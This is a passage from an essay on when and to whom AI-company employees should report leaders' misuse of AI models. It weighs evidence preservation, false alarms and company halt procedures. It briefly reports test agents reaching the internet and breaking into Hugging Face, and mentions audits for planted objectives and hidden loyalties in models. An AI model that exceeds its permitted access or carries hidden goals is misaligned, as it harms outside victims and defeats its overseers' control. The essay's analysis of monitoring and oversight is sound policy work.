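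If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the engineer should also send the European Commission an anonymous report in the first month. The Commission did not get answers to its October questions until late November, and it would then need time to evaluate the model. A report in the fifth month would probably be too late to affect the release.

That would leave the second and third months for an audit. In Anthropic's experiment, teams with access to the training data found a planted objective within three days, but a loyalty that leaders had worked to hide might take much longer to find. If nobody has secured the data or started an audit by the end of the fourth month, the case for going public becomes much stronger. A newspaper would then have a few weeks to check the story, and government customers could still ask questions before they bought the model.

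### When to skip a step

An employee may have good reason to skip a reporting channel that the accused controls. AIWI, replying to a comment on *Call on AI Companies*, says that reports going straight to the managers involved in the misconduct are "sadly not uncommon". But this doesn't justify also skipping an independent director whom the employee can reach directly.

If the accused may destroy evidence, the first recipient should be someone who can copy or seize it without asking them. That could be a prosecutor, a director with a trustworthy contact in the security team, or the cloud provider, once investigators have told it to preserve the data. A reporter is a poor first choice because reporters can't make the company preserve evidence.

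If harm is near, the employee should start with whoever can stop it, even if that person has no power over the company. In the break-in case, that person is the victim. For a suppressed finding about biological weapons, it might be the safety committee that can delay the release.

These three reasons rarely justify starting with the public. The private-use case is the main exception, because the leaders break no clear law. An employee might also go public early if the officials who could act are close to the accused. European law sometimes protects employees who do this, but American law usually doesn't.

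### Telling several recipients at once

Reporting to several recipients at once reduces the risk that one person will misunderstand the warning or fail to act on it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled incidents in early July did not know how much this mattered. A report that also goes to the SEC can secure the employee's Dodd-Frank protection before anyone at the company can retaliate.

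Every new recipient could reveal the employee's identity or alert the accused. Recipients can also interfere with each other. If a director confronts the chief executive while the FBI is applying for a warrant, the chief executive may have the logs deleted before agents can seize them. Each recipient might also assume that another is already handling the problem.

An employee can reduce these risks by spacing the reports a few hours apart and telling each recipient who else has the warning. The lawyer can ask investigators whether an early call to a director would help or hurt their work. But the lawyer should set a deadline for their answer, since waiting for permission could turn nearly simultaneous reports into a slow sequence.

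### The cost of a false alarm

Acting quickly means acting on weaker evidence, and sometimes the accusation will be wrong. Suppose that acting on a true accusation brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one has a cost C. Then a recipient should act if the probability p that the accusation is true satisfies:

p > C / (B + C)

For example, copying the logs might cost $50,000 in staff time if the accusation is false and save $5 million if it is true. Copying them is then worthwhile if the accusation has more than about a 1% chance of being true. A 14-day shutdown that costs $140 million if the accusation is false and prevents $500 million of harm if it is true is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 22%. These numbers are invented and the real ones would be hard to estimate, but the example shows why a recipient can preserve evidence on a suspicion that would not justify a shutdown.

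Beri and Baker point out that if authorities often punish companies over false reports, companies have less reason to obey the law, because they expect punishment either way. They think the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to punishment. That is right about companies' incentives, but even false tips that fail take up investigators' time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people.

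Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is a good model for an urgent public warning. It described what had happened and stated that the company did not know which model the attacker had used. On 30 July, two weeks after that announcement, Hugging Face had to correct what it had written about the role of third parties in a later, more detailed account, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Such a mistake does far more damage when it wrongly names someone as a criminal. An employee who must go public early can describe the intrusion, ask the victim to check its records, and leave investigators to determine who ordered it.

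### What companies and governments could prepare

The easiest way to save time is to preserve logs automatically. A company could copy every instruction given to its unreleased models into storage that no executive can alter or delete, and have an outside firm hold the keys. An employee would then have less reason to copy documents, and a recipient could spend the first day checking the allegation. The logs would be valuable to thieves and contain private information, so access should require the approval of a court or a committee of independent directors. The system would also miss spoken orders and any model run outside it.

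Companies can also decide in advance when to halt a model. After the July attack, OpenAI announced that it would aim to have its monitoring systems notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff on call around the clock can stop the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

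This reverses the decision staff faced on 27 June, when they let the test continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is the company's own estimate, made afterwards, but even a few hours' warning would have been useful.

The arrangement would work less well against a chief executive. OpenAI designed it for models that misbehave, and the people who receive the alerts work for the person who may have given the order. The chief executive could tell them that the attack was an authorised test, and they might reasonably accept this as proof of a false alarm. A company could fix this by also sending any alert that involves an executive to a board committee and requiring a director's signature before the activity resumes. The directors would need someone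 on call at night.

Even a company that wants to stop a model may need days to find every copy. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. An outside authority would probably take longer, especially if the accused were hiding copies. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which Lau and colleagues describe, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would make it quicker to halt a model, but if leaders were misusing it, it would also matter who could order the halt. An up-to-date list of where each model runs, available to a board committee or a court, would help whoever had that power.

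Recipients can prepare too. A board that creates a special committee before it needs one can give it a lawyer and an evaluator to call at short notice. Prosecutors can decide in advance which experts will read a model's logs. They should also check that their software can analyse those logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days.
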